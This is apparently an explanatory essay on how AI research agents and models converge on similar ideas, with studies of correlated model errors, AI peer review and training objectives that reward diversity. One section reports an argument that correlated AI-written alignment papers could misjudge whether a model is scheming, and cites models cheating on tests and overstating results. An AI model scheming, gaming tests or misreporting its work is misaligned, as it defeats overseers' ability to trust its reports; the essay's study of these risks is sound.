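- Novelty bonus: maximize R(y) + λ · s(y), where λ sets the value of surprise.

Suppose one method scores 61 for surprise and closes 34 percent of the gap, while another scores 95 and closes 33 percent. Under the filter, the first method wins because surprise above 60 adds nothing to a method's score. With a bonus of 0.1 points for each point of surprise, the second would win, 42.5 to 40.1.

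The filter also tests novelty rather than diversity. The judge compares a proposal with earlier published work, so five versions of one surprising method could all pass.

The filter changed the winning methods. The table gives the surprise rating and the share of the gap closed for the best method in each run.

| Problem | Surprise, no filter | Surprise, filter | Gap closed, no filter | Gap closed, filter |
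|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 39 | 64 | 23% | 34% |
| Power seeking | 42 | 66 | 41% | 41% |

A filter can only remove options, so it cannot raise the best possible score. If the 11-point gain on sycophancy is real, the unfiltered agents had missed a better method, even though self-distillation was a reasonable choice. But the gain could be partly luck, because there was only one filtered run for each problem, and the unfiltered sycophancy runs in the earlier test ranged from 17.1 to 29.4 percent when the researchers changed the available tools.

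The researchers then tested the winners with Petri, a tool in which one AI model generates conversations that might provoke bad behavior in another. The surprising method was far safer than the ordinary one on power seeking, although the two had the same benchmark score. It did worse than the ordinary one on sycophancy, and only slightly better than no training.

### Why different directions helped only once

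The weak-to-strong study suggests that sending agents in different directions helps a great deal. The jailbreak test found no benefit, but the two experiments differ in many ways.

| | Weak-to-strong study | Jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Agents per team | 9 | 5 |
| Teams per condition | 1 | 7 |
| Starting points | Vague directions | Complete methods from human experts |
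| Shared literature survey | None described | Yes |
| Diversity later in the run | Higher with different directions | Equally low in all teams |
| Score | Faster rise and higher result with different directions | No clear difference |

The simplest explanation is chance. The April test had one team per condition, so its result could reflect a single good discovery by the directed team. The jailbreak result is more reliable for that problem because the test had seven teams per condition.

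The different directions may also have worked because the agents kept following them. In the April study, the directed agents stayed spread out. On jailbreaks, the teams with five ideas lost their lead in diversity within about 20 methods and had little more than one approach by the second half of the run. The jailbreak test shows that a diverse start did not help, but it provides little evidence about lasting diversity. Researchers could test that by requiring each agent to stay with its approach for a fixed number of attempts.

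Agents may do better with vague directions than with complete methods. "Look inside the model" leaves an agent free to find a version that works, while a complete method may be flawed, and the agent first has to implement it faithfully. This would fit Wen and colleagues' experience with the pool of specific ideas. It would also fit *MLRC-Bench* (2025), a test of agents on machine-learning research problems, in which extra ideas from people or another AI system did not consistently improve results. That paper notes that agents also struggle to implement good ideas.

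The shared survey may have made the human ideas redundant, because every agent on the jailbreak teams could already read about many methods. Claude Opus 4.8 may also be better than Opus 4.6 at choosing a direction without help. Finally, the problems may differ. If one family of methods is best against jailbreaks, agents should converge on it from any starting point. If weak-to-strong supervision has several good solutions that are hard to find, more starting points give a team more chances to find one.

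Neither study tested these explanations against each other. An experiment could do this by running several teams on both problems with the same model while varying the survey and the type of starting idea separately.

### First ideas in machine-learning competitions

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) examined many more runs. It used MLE-bench, a set of 75 tasks from the machine-learning competition website Kaggle. An agent writes a program, runs it, sees how well it does and improves it. The benchmark awards medals based on how the final result would have ranked among the human entrants.

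The researchers collected 11,000 runs by agents built on six language models. Each agent started with up to five ideas, and the researchers recorded the kind of machine-learning model each idea called for, such as decision trees or a neural network for images. Agents whose choices varied more, as measured by entropy, won more medals (correlation 0.57).

This correlation does not show that diversity caused the medals. The agents formed two clusters, one with stronger language models and one with weaker ones, and a better model may both know more techniques and write better programs. The entropy also covers all the tasks together, so an agent that always chose decision trees for tables and neural networks for images would have fairly high entropy, although it considered only one approach for each task. Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore also counted the different approaches among the first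 five ideas for a task. The averages ranged from a little over two to almost four, and agents with higher averages again tended to do better.

They then ran a controlled experiment with one language model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 of the tasks, with ten runs per task. The researchers told the ordinary agents to vary their ideas, showed them descriptions of their earlier ideas, and asked for a simple idea first and more advanced ones later. They did not ask the comparison agents for variety or increasing complexity, and used the earlier ideas to request similar ones. The comparison agents performed worse.

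This experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation was that a narrow start can hurt performance, because both groups used the same model. But the change also removed the progression from simple to advanced ideas, which could affect performance by itself. Explicitly asking for similar ideas is also a stronger intervention than leaving diversity out of the objective. In the clinic example, this is like comparing a manager who asks for different plans with one who asks for more reminders, without including a manager who leaves the choice open.

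The design of the agent also affected how varied its ideas were. Of two agent programs that used OpenAI's o3 as the language model, one chose decision trees or image networks for 70 percent of its first ideas, while the other spread about the same share over four kinds of approach.

### Training a model on the results of its ideas

In the studies above, the score affected what the agents read and which methods they pursued, but it did not change the language model. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B, an open language model, to propose research ideas, using reinforcement learning with experimental results as the reward. A second AI system turned each idea into code, ran the experiment and returned the result.

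They used two research problems and trained a separate copy of Qwen on each. In the first, an idea had to improve a procedure for training a small model on mathematics, and the reward was that model's accuracy. In the second, an idea had to improve the training of a small text model within 25 minutes, and the reward was 1 divided by that model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. An idea earned 0 if its code failed. In each round of training, Qwen proposed 256 ideas for the first problem or 128 for the second, and GRPO made the higher-scoring ideas more likely.

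The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 on the mathematics problem after 40 rounds of training, and from 0.194 to 0.246 on the text problem after 68 rounds. The best reward in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend. Si and colleagues argue that the best reward matters more than the average, because research depends more on the best idea than on the average one.

On the text problem, the model concentrated on two simple changes. One replaced a component called RMSNorm with a similar one called LayerNorm. The other averaged the text model's parameters over several points in its training. Before reinforcement learning, 51 of 128 ideas (40 percent) used one of these changes. By the end, 119 of 128 (93 percent) did.

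The rewards help to explain this. The unmodified code for the text problem had a loss of 3.255, for a reward of 0.307. The best idea that Si and colleagues found by any method reduced the loss to about 3.141, for a reward of 0.318. This major improvement added only 0.011 to the reward, while a failed program lost 0.307. Even that idea's code would have to work more than 96 percent of the time to average a higher reward than a harmless change that always runs.

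Much of the increase in the average reward may therefore have come from fewer failures. If every working idea had scored about the same as the unmodified code, the rise from 0.194 to 0.246 would mean that the share of working ideas grew from about 63 to 80 percent. Even after training, the average idea scored lower than the unmodified code.

Si and colleagues also found that ideas failed more often when the model had reasoned longer before proposing them. The reasoning became much shorter during training, while the ideas stayed about the same length. The researchers suspect that long reasoning led to more complex ideas, which were harder to turn into working code. If so, the reward depended on the skill of the system that wrote the code as well as the quality of the idea.

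The two simple changes were also common from the start. As in the earlier examples of reinforcement learning, an idea that the model already often proposes collects more reward, so training reinforces it more. Si and colleagues tried to counter the narrowing with a penalty for similar ideas, a reward for length, and prompts that included ideas from earlier rounds, but stopped these trials early because they saw no clear gains. An evolutionary search that also learned from executed ideas found much better methods, but it used stronger language models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

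## Costs that the score does not register

Whether the narrowing that Si and colleagues observed costs anything depends on how people use the proposals.

Scoring each item separately does not account for three possible disadvantages of a list of five reminders. The clinic's manager has less to choose from. If one assumption behind the reminders is false, all five plans may fail. And if other clinics use similar AI systems, they may all end up with the same idea.

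The loss of choice is easy to miss because a list of five plans looks like a range of options. Managers often know things that the score leaves out. For example, the clinic might share a building with a charity whose minibus is idle most mornings, which would make transport nearly free. The manager could use that knowledge if the list included a transport plan, but five reminder plans offer only a choice of channel and wording. A manager who already has transport in mind can ask for it, so the loss falls mostly on someone who assumes the list covers everything the clinic could do.

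### Plans that fail together

Suppose the clinic runs three plans: a text message, an automated call, and a text in the patient's first language. Each has a 20 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. If the plans can fail only because the phone numbers on file are out of date, they fail together, and the chance that all three fail is 20 percent. Each plan has the same item score in both cases.

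Most real cases lie in between. Let *c* be the chance that the shared assumption is false, and *q* the chance that a plan fails for its own reasons when the assumption holds. Each plan then fails with probability c + (1 − c)q, and all three fail with probability c + (1 − c)q³. Each plan's total risk is 20 percent throughout the table.

| Chance that the shared assumption is false | Chance of failing for its own reasons otherwise | Chance that all three fail |
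|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 15.8% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 10.1% |
| 20% | 0% | 20% |

Even a 5 percent risk of a shared failure makes losing all three plans almost seven times as likely as it would be if they failed independently. Adding more phone-based plans cannot bring that chance below *c*, the risk of the shared failure.

Counting the approaches in a set of proposals can miss an assumption they share. A same-day booking scheme that texts patients about free slots is a different approach from phone reminders, but both need patients' phone numbers. A reminder sent by post does not need them, even though it is only a variant of the reminder approach.

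Shared assumptions also make plans succeed together. If three plans each have an 80 percent chance of working, all three work 80 percent of the time when they depend on one assumption, but only 51 percent of the time when they are independent. The shared assumption therefore hurts a clinic that wants a fallback but helps one that needs all three plans to work.

### An argument about AI-generated research

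*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI research agents. It considers a plan in which agents do a growing share of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The research would produce an estimate of the probability that the next, more capable model is not scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). Developers would use this estimate to decide whether to deploy the model.

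In their example, agents write ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is safe, but all ten assume the same theory of how such models behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose safe and scheming models are initially equally likely, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is safe. Ten independent papers would raise the odds of safety to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, which leaves a 0.1 percent chance of scheming. If the shared theory makes all ten results right or wrong together, they count as one result, the odds are 2 to 1, and the chance of scheming is 33 percent. The combined estimate could therefore be badly wrong even if every paper is correct within its stated uncertainty.

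Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to the agents' shared weights and training data, human reviewers' shared biases, and common methods and concepts. Some links are easy to spot, such as two papers that use the same technique, but others may go unnoticed. A group of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them look related. Agents may also produce more papers than people can check carefully. If developers train agents on human approval, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers overlook.

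Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI research would be more correlated than human research. They cite cases in which current models cheated on tests or overstated their results, but they do not measure how often errors in AI-written papers coincide. Their claim also needs a comparison with human researchers, who share assumptions too. The paper mentions the aether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without good evidence.

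### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures shared errors on a simpler task, comparing 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. Random choice is a low baseline, because people also choose some wrong answers more often than others.

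Shared errors limit what a vote among models can achieve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. The vote fell short even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions.

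Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events. These figures are harder to interpret because some of the correlation would arise even between excellent forecasters. If two forecasters both give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads, their errors are identical on every toss.

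Peer review is closer to the case that concerns Bowkis and colleagues. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21 percent of their criticisms, and pairs of human reviewers in 3 percent. The AI reviewers may have converged partly because they were limited to five criticisms each and had to pick the main problems, while human reviews averaged almost nine. The scientists rated GPT-5.2's criticisms above those of the best human reviewer of each paper, and about a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human had. A single AI reviewer can therefore add to a human panel, although a second one adds less.

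Reviews at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, have also become more alike. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) measured the overlap between two reviews of the same paper as the number of problems they shared divided by the number in the shorter list. Overlap rose from 12.0 percent for the 2026 conference to 21.3 percent for 2027. For 2026, a third review added an average of 6.12 problems that were not in the first two, and for 2027 it added 5.46. Pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped more than unflagged pairs for the same paper. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8 to 14.5 percent, and Gusev does not claim that AI use caused the increase. A language model extracted and matched the problems, and Gusev checked the matching only against other language models, which could share its errors.

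Two reviewers who report the same real flaw overlap without sharing an error. The shared failures that matter are flaws that every reviewer misses. Song (2026) tested for these more directly in *When Does a Second Model Help?* by planting 150 errors in code and documents. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7 percent of them, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7 percent. However, two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. The experiment is also weak evidence because some of its records lack the models' original output.

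### Many users with similar ideas

An applicant for a research grant wants one proposal to succeed, while the funding agency may want a varied portfolio. Qian, Wen and colleagues studied both sides in *The Rise of Large Language Models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, August 2026). They obtained about 5,700 confidential proposals from two large American universities and about 131,000 public award records, all for grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF) or the National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 2021 and 2025.

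The researchers estimated how much of each abstract a language model had written or changed by comparing its wording with abstracts from 2021 and with AI rewrites of those abstracts. To measure distinctiveness, they ranked the abstracts from 0 to 100 by their average embedding distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before. Abstracts at the 75th percentile of estimated AI use ranked about 5 points lower than those at the 25th among NSF awards, and about 4 points lower among NIH awards.

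At NIH, the same difference in AI use was associated with a 4-percentage-point higher chance of funding and about 5 percent more publications, but no significant increase in highly cited papers. At NSF, the researchers found no significant link with funding or publications. According to Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026), the agencies still differed when the team looked only at biomedical research. The researchers told Northwestern University that they could only speculate about why NIH favored such proposals.

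The regressions by Qian and colleagues show only an association between AI use and less distinctive proposals, though they write that language models are "reshaping" research funding. They compare proposals by the same scientist, which rules out stable differences between scientists, such as talent or a taste for safe topics, but not differences between projects. A scientist might use a chatbot for a routine proposal and write an unusual one without it, in which case the routine project would explain both the AI use and the low distinctiveness.

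The measure also has limits. Rewriting an abstract with AI could put a bold idea into standard phrases, which would bring the abstract's embedding closer to those of earlier abstracts without changing the research. A scientist who got the whole idea from a chatbot but wrote the abstract without one would count as a light user. Distance from last year's awards also measures novelty rather than diversity.

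If the association at NIH is causal, though, applicants have a reason to keep using the tools even as the range of funded ideas shrinks. Reviewers who score one application at a time would see clearer proposals but wouldn't notice the shrinking range.

### Comparing models with people

The human baseline that was missing from the *Artificial Hivemind* comparison is available for some creative tasks. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, compare the average similarity of two AI answers, κ_AI, with that of two answers people wrote without AI, κ_human. Similarity runs from 0 to 1. From these averages they calculate

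excess crowding Δ = max(0, κ_AI − κ_human)

diversity ratio ρ = (1 − κ_AI) / (1 − κ_human)

A ratio of 1 or more means the model's answers are no more alike than people's. For smartphone slogans, the average similarity was about 0.60 among people's answers and 0.93 among GPT-5.4's, which gives an excess of about 0.33 and a ratio of about 0.18.

Azad and Baten tested three models on very short stories, unusual uses for everyday objects, and slogans. They asked for one answer per request, first with a neutral prompt and then with prompts that described 32 different personalities.

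| Model | Stories, neutral → personalities | Object uses, neutral → personalities | Slogans, neutral → personalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.37 → 0.62 | 0.53 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 → 0.70 | 0.31 → 0.74 | 0.67 → 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.45 → 0.72 | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.66 → 0.93 |

With neutral prompts, every ratio was well below 1. Adding personalities to the prompts raised the ratio in eight of nine cases, and no model had the most crowded outputs on every task, so crowding depends on the prompt and the task as well as the model.

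These ratios come from embeddings, which also reflect style. When Azad and Baten instead checked whether two answers named the same use for an object, the ratios were 0.87 for GPT-5.4, 0.72 for Claude and 0.94 for Gemini. These are closer to 1, but the models' answers can still repeat much more often than people's. If two people named the same use 5 percent of the time, a ratio of 0.87 would mean that two GPT-5.4 answers did so about 17 percent of the time.

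Azad and Baten estimate how much a user loses to crowding by assuming a loss of γ(1 − exp(−XΔ)), where γ is the value of being distinctive, X is the number of other users of the same model, and Δ is excess similarity. With ten other users, the loss is between 73 and 96 percent of γ, depending on the model and task. These figures are illustrations, not measurements of harm, because the formula uses excess similarity as if it were the chance of a damaging overlap. The experiment also used only the models' own answers, while real users choose among suggestions and edit them.

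γ varies widely. A slogan loses much of its value if a competitor has the same one, but a clinic's reminders work just as well if a clinic in the next town sends them too. Clinics as a group still lose out, because nobody learns how well transport would have worked.

### When convergence costs little

Variants of an approach with strong evidence behind it save work because staff can reuse the same software, training and data, whereas a transport plan needs new estimates of demand, insurance and cost. In the August study of research agents, wider exploration was not associated with better scores. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that proposals closer to recently funded work may be clearer, better matched to what reviewers expect, or easier to prepare.

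Users also have less reason to want alternatives when the score covers everything they care about. If a program has to sort a list correctly and quickly, and the tests check both under realistic conditions, a second algorithm adds little once one passes. The clinic's score is much less complete because it leaves out the minibus and the old phone numbers.

Disagreement between reviewers can also be noise. When two committees at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference independently judged the same submissions, each rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues that human reviewers' errors partly cancel out, while AI reviewers' errors do not. However, averaging across panels does not help an author whose paper is judged by only one. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) found that training a reviewing model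 on AI-written reviews narrowed its ratings, but cautions that greater diversity does not necessarily mean better reviews.

Perhaps the best reason not to worry about a lack of variety is that a failed approach is easy to replace. The clinic can stop sending text messages after a month and try something else, so it doesn't need five approaches in advance as long as it can get another one later. This works if the failure is visible and the manager finds its cause. If the text messages fail because the phone numbers are old and the manager switches to automated calls, the clinic loses a second month to the same problem.

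Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated trial and correction fixes undetected errors in most fields. They make an exception for deciding whether a very capable AI system is safe to deploy, because the first serious mistake could be catastrophic.

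## Training objectives that pay for diversity

A developer can change the training score to encourage a model to have alternatives ready before its first choice fails. Some methods score a group of answers by its best member. Others add a measure of difference to the score, or change how often a perfectly trained model would give each good answer.

### Rewarding the best of several attempts

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*,

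pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Ordinary training on right and wrong answers maximizes pass@1, which is *p*, the probability that a single answer is correct. On one known problem, pass@k is also highest at *p* = 1. A model can reach that by giving the same right answer every time, and a second working approach would then raise neither score.

The optimum changes when the model can't tell which approach a problem needs. Suppose approach A solves 60 percent of a set of problems, approach B solves the other 40 percent, and nothing in the wording distinguishes them. If the model picks A with probability *q*, two attempts succeed with probability

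0.6 × [1 − (1 − q)²] + 0.4 × (1 − q²)

The slope of this expression is 1.2(1 − q) − 0.8q, which is zero at q = 0.6. The best policy therefore picks A 60 percent of the time and succeeds on 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 76 percent of problems. A policy that always picks A succeeds on 60 percent of problems, however many attempts the model makes.

| Attempts | Best share of A | Success with that many attempts | Success with one attempt |
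|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 76% | 52% |
| 8 | 51% | 99.6% | 50% |

With two attempts, the best policy still fails on 24 percent of problems because the attempts are independent and may both use the wrong approach. A model that wrote both attempts in one reply could always succeed by using approach A in the first and B in the second.

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generalizes this idea by replacing the single reward function with a distribution over possible reward functions and scoring sets of answers with a nonlinear rule. Diversity is then a rational response to not knowing which reward function is right. For the clinic, training therefore has to reflect the uncertainty in the forecasts. If the reward is always 0.70 for reminders and 0.65 for transport, a reminder scores highest however many plans the model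 proposes, so training never favors proposing transport.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, show how to train on pass@k. The model makes *n* attempts at a problem, of which *c* are right. The share of all groups of *k* attempts that contain at least one right answer is an unbiased estimate of pass@k:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Each right attempt then earns k/n. Each wrong attempt earns k/n times the chance that *k* − 1 of the other attempts, chosen at random, include a right one. With four attempts and k = 2, the credits are:

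| Right attempts out of 4 | Credit for a right attempt | Credit for a wrong attempt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Once three of the four attempts are right, every pair contains a right answer, and training stops favoring right answers over wrong ones. This suits a user who will try two answers, but not a user who will try only the first. *RSPO* (2025) gives a more extreme example. A model that is right half the time fails ten times in a row less than once in a thousand, so training for ten attempts provides almost no signal to improve it further.

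When answers are not scored simply as right or wrong, the equivalent objective is *max@k*, the expected highest score among *k* attempts. Under this objective, a weak answer can get credit just for being in a group with a strong one, which *RSPO* calls "hitchhiking". Walder and Karkhanis prefer a version that credits each answer only with how much it raises the group's best score. If the reminder scores 0.70 and the transport plan scores 0.65, the reminder gets a credit of 0.05 and the transport plan gets none. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes another estimator, which keeps the average credit at zero to make training more stable.

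Walder and Karkhanis trained the open model Gemma 2 9B on mathematics, programming and an easy subset of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved in one attempt and within 16 attempts.

| Task | Trained for 1 attempt: 1 / 16 | Trained for 8 attempts: 1 / 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.2 / 42.6 | 20.7 / 48.4 |
| Programming | 37.7 / 61.0 | 35.8 / 71.9 |
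| Puzzles | 2.0 / 8.2 | 26.7 / 44.5 |

On mathematics and programming, the model improved when given many attempts and got slightly worse when given one. On the puzzles, it improved in both cases. Ordinary training had stalled there, and the model solved only 12 percent of the training puzzles even once, compared with 84 percent under pass@8. A model can't learn from successes it never samples, so exploration probably mattered more on these puzzles than on the other tasks. Walder and Karkhanis also tried training for eight attempts at first and for one attempt later, which kept most of the benefit without lowering pass@1.

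These figures measure success rather than the number of different approaches. A model might solve more problems in 16 attempts because its arithmetic errors vary between attempts, even if it uses the same approach each time.

Training for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, can lower single-attempt accuracy by more than it raises pass@k. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) trained a small mathematics model for pass@8 in five runs. Pass@8 rose by 1.65 percentage points to 85.45 percent, while pass@1 fell by 2.40 points to 67.67 percent.

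The cause must lie in the mixture of problems, because on any single problem the two objectives push the model in the same direction. Pass@k only multiplies the push by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. At k = 8, this factor is about 3.8 for a problem that the model solves 10 percent of the time and less than a millionth for one it solves 90 percent of the time. Since all problems share the model's parameters, learning to solve the hard ones can make the model worse at the easy ones. The 60–40 example is an extreme case in which every increase in the probability of A helps with one group of problems and hurts with the other.

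Barakat and colleagues also calculated the direction of training for 656 problems, 29 of them very hard and 627 easy. Under pass@k, the hard problems influenced that direction so much that following it would have lowered pass@1. The set left out problems of medium difficulty, however, so a normal training set might show less conflict between pass@k and pass@1.

### Adding a diversity term

A developer can also measure the difference between proposals and include it in the score. Suppose the distance between two reminder plans is 0.1 and the distance between a reminder and a transport plan is 0.9. If the clinic adds *w* times the distance to the sum of the item scores, its two shortlists score

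- two reminders: 1.40 + 0.1w
- reminder and transport: 1.35 + 0.9w

The mixed shortlist scores higher if 0.8w is greater than 0.05, so any weight above 0.0625 adds transport to the shortlist. This threshold depends on the distance measure. Embeddings put different ideas about the same request much closer together. If they gave a distance of only 0.3 between reminders and transport, the weight would have to exceed 0.25.

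Multiplying quality by diversity avoids having to choose a weight. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, do this in a method called DARLING:

1. The model writes several answers to a request.
2. A reward model or a program scores each answer for quality.
3. A classifier decides which answers say essentially the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it.
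4. The training procedure multiplies quality by diversity and makes answers with an above-average product more likely.

Suppose a model proposes four reminder plans and one transport plan. Each reminder plan differs from only one of the other four, so its reward is 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.175. The transport plan differs from all four, so its reward is 0.65 × 1 = 0.65. This is above the average of 0.27, so training makes transport plans more likely. If the model could propose only these two approaches, their rewards would be equal when reminders made up about 52 percent of its replies.

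Li and colleagues compared DARLING with ordinary reinforcement learning (GRPO) on two open Llama models. They had GPT-4o judge quality by comparing answers in pairs, and used *NoveltyBench* to count distinct answers.

| Model | Training | Win rate for quality | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| | GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| | DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None added | 44.6% | 2.95 |
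| | GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| | DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

The classifier that DARLING uses during training was trained on the same human labels as the one that counts distinct answers in *NoveltyBench*, so that count is not an independent test of DARLING. Competition mathematics provides better evidence because a program checks the answers. DARLING raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy there from 23.4 to 26.9 percent with one attempt and from 53.4 to 61.0 percent with 128 attempts.

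Part of DARLING's gain in distinct answers depended on leaving out a step in GRPO. GRPO normally divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which magnifies small, noisy differences between similar answers. When Li and colleagues put this step back, the 8B model gave only 3.35 distinct answers. Removing it from GRPO without adding a diversity term raised the count only from 2.08 to 2.28, so most of the improvement required both changes. Whether the researchers added the diversity term to the reward or multiplied the two mattered less. Adding them, after putting both on the same scale, gave 5.23 distinct answers and a win rate of 53.2 percent.

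*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores whole sets, multiplying each set's average reward by its diversity, and gives every member the same credit. With the clinic's distances, two reminders score 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.07, and a reminder with a transport plan scores 0.675 × 0.9 = 0.61. Shared credit can keep an untuned approach in use while it improves, but it can also keep a plan that will never work. A reminder with a plan that saves no appointments would score 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315, well above the 0.07 for two good reminders.

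*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) measures diversity with a determinant, a number computed from the table of similarities between all the answers in a set. The determinant equals the squared volume that the answers' embeddings span. For two answers with similarity *s*, it is 1 − s². If similarity is 1 minus distance, two reminders have a similarity of 0.9 and a determinant of 0.19, while a reminder and a transport plan have a similarity of 0.1 and a determinant of 0.99.

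The determinant penalizes duplicates more heavily than the average distance does. In a set of two identical reminders and two identical transport plans, the average distance is still 0.6, because four of the six pairs are 0.9 apart. The determinant is 0, because the second copy of each plan adds no volume. According to the paper, the method depends on the quality of the embeddings, and the model can learn to exploit the combined objective when the reward only checks the final outcome.

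### Changing how often the model gives each good answer

Under the usual KL penalty, even a perfectly trained model keeps two equally good answers at their starting ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that all good answers end up with the same probability. They call the method Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. The developer sets a standard for what counts as good and picks an anchor *z*, a good answer that the reference model already gives often. Every other good answer *y* then gets the reward

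R_new(y) = R(z) + β log [π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)]

Substituting this into the earlier formula for the trained model cancels the difference in starting probability. If a reminder with a reward of 0.70 starts 30 times as likely as a good transport plan, the two become equally likely when the transport plan's reward is β × log 30 higher than the reminder's. At β = 0.01, the difference is 0.034, so the transport plan's new reward is 0.734.

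In tests on language models and a model that designs molecules, MARA increased diversity without lowering quality. It requires a sensible quality standard, because an answer that barely passes becomes as likely as the best one. MARA also equalizes the probabilities of individual answers rather than those of approaches. Suppose a model can word the reminder in 30 ways and the transport plan in only one, and all 31 answers are equally likely. MARA then changes nothing, and 97 percent of the good replies are still reminders.

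A more conservative goal is to keep the solutions the model could find before training. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) uses forward KL and similar penalties that repeatedly compare the model with samples from its earlier version. It reports better results on mathematics and database queries, whether the model gets one attempt or several. However, as in the earlier analysis of forward penalties, preserving common solutions does not make a rare one more likely.

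*Inverse probability scaling*, the method of Sinha and colleagues, removes the advantage that common outcomes have in training. The model produces a group of answers, and the training procedure divides each answer's reward by the frequency of its outcome in the group. In a group with nine reminders and one transport plan, each reminder's reward becomes 0.70 / 0.9 = 0.78 and the transport plan's becomes 0.65 / 0.1 = 6.5. A lower limit on the frequency prevents very rare outcomes from receiving enormous rewards.

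Without a KL penalty, training stops changing the model when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. If the only three outcomes are reminders, transport and same-day booking, with rewards of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, their probabilities are then about 36, 33 and 31 percent.

The average reward is then 0.653, compared with the 0.70 that the clinic would get from reminders alone. That is a small loss in exchange for three approaches, but it grows quickly if the model can also produce many weak plans. Ten further plans with a reward of 0.10 each would take about 34 percent of the replies and lower the average to 0.47. A developer can reduce this loss by raising the rewards to a power. With the tenth power, the three good plans get about 59, 28 and 13 percent of the replies, and the weak plans almost disappear. A much higher power would concentrate the replies on a single approach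 again.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on the three kinds of puzzle mentioned earlier, where they could list every valid solution. The table shows the percentage of valid solutions that appeared among the model's samples.

| Puzzle | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| Block structures | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
| Logical formulas | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

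In one molecule design task with a limit of 10,000 evaluations, the method found 1,580 different molecules above a demanding quality threshold, while an established method found 418.

The results depended on the settings. The 43.9 percent in the table is the best result from 15 combinations of group size and lower limit tested on causal graphs. Groups of four answers gave only 17.6 percent, hardly more than GRPO, and groups of 32 gave between 25.6 and 35.3 percent. Small groups also often miss rare outcomes, which the method then can't reward. If the transport plan has a probability of 2 percent, it will be absent from 72 percent of groups of 16.

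*Generative flow networks*, or *GFlowNets*, are also trained to produce answers in proportion to their rewards. They build an answer step by step and treat probability like water in branching pipes. The flow into each partial answer must equal the flow out, and the flow into each finished answer must equal its reward. Suppose the clinic's plans are a text reminder and an email reminder, each with a reward of 0.70, and a transport plan with a reward of 0.65. The reminder branch then carries 1.40 and the transport branch 0.65, so a perfectly trained network starts with reminders 68 percent of the time. Adding another reminder variant would raise that share.

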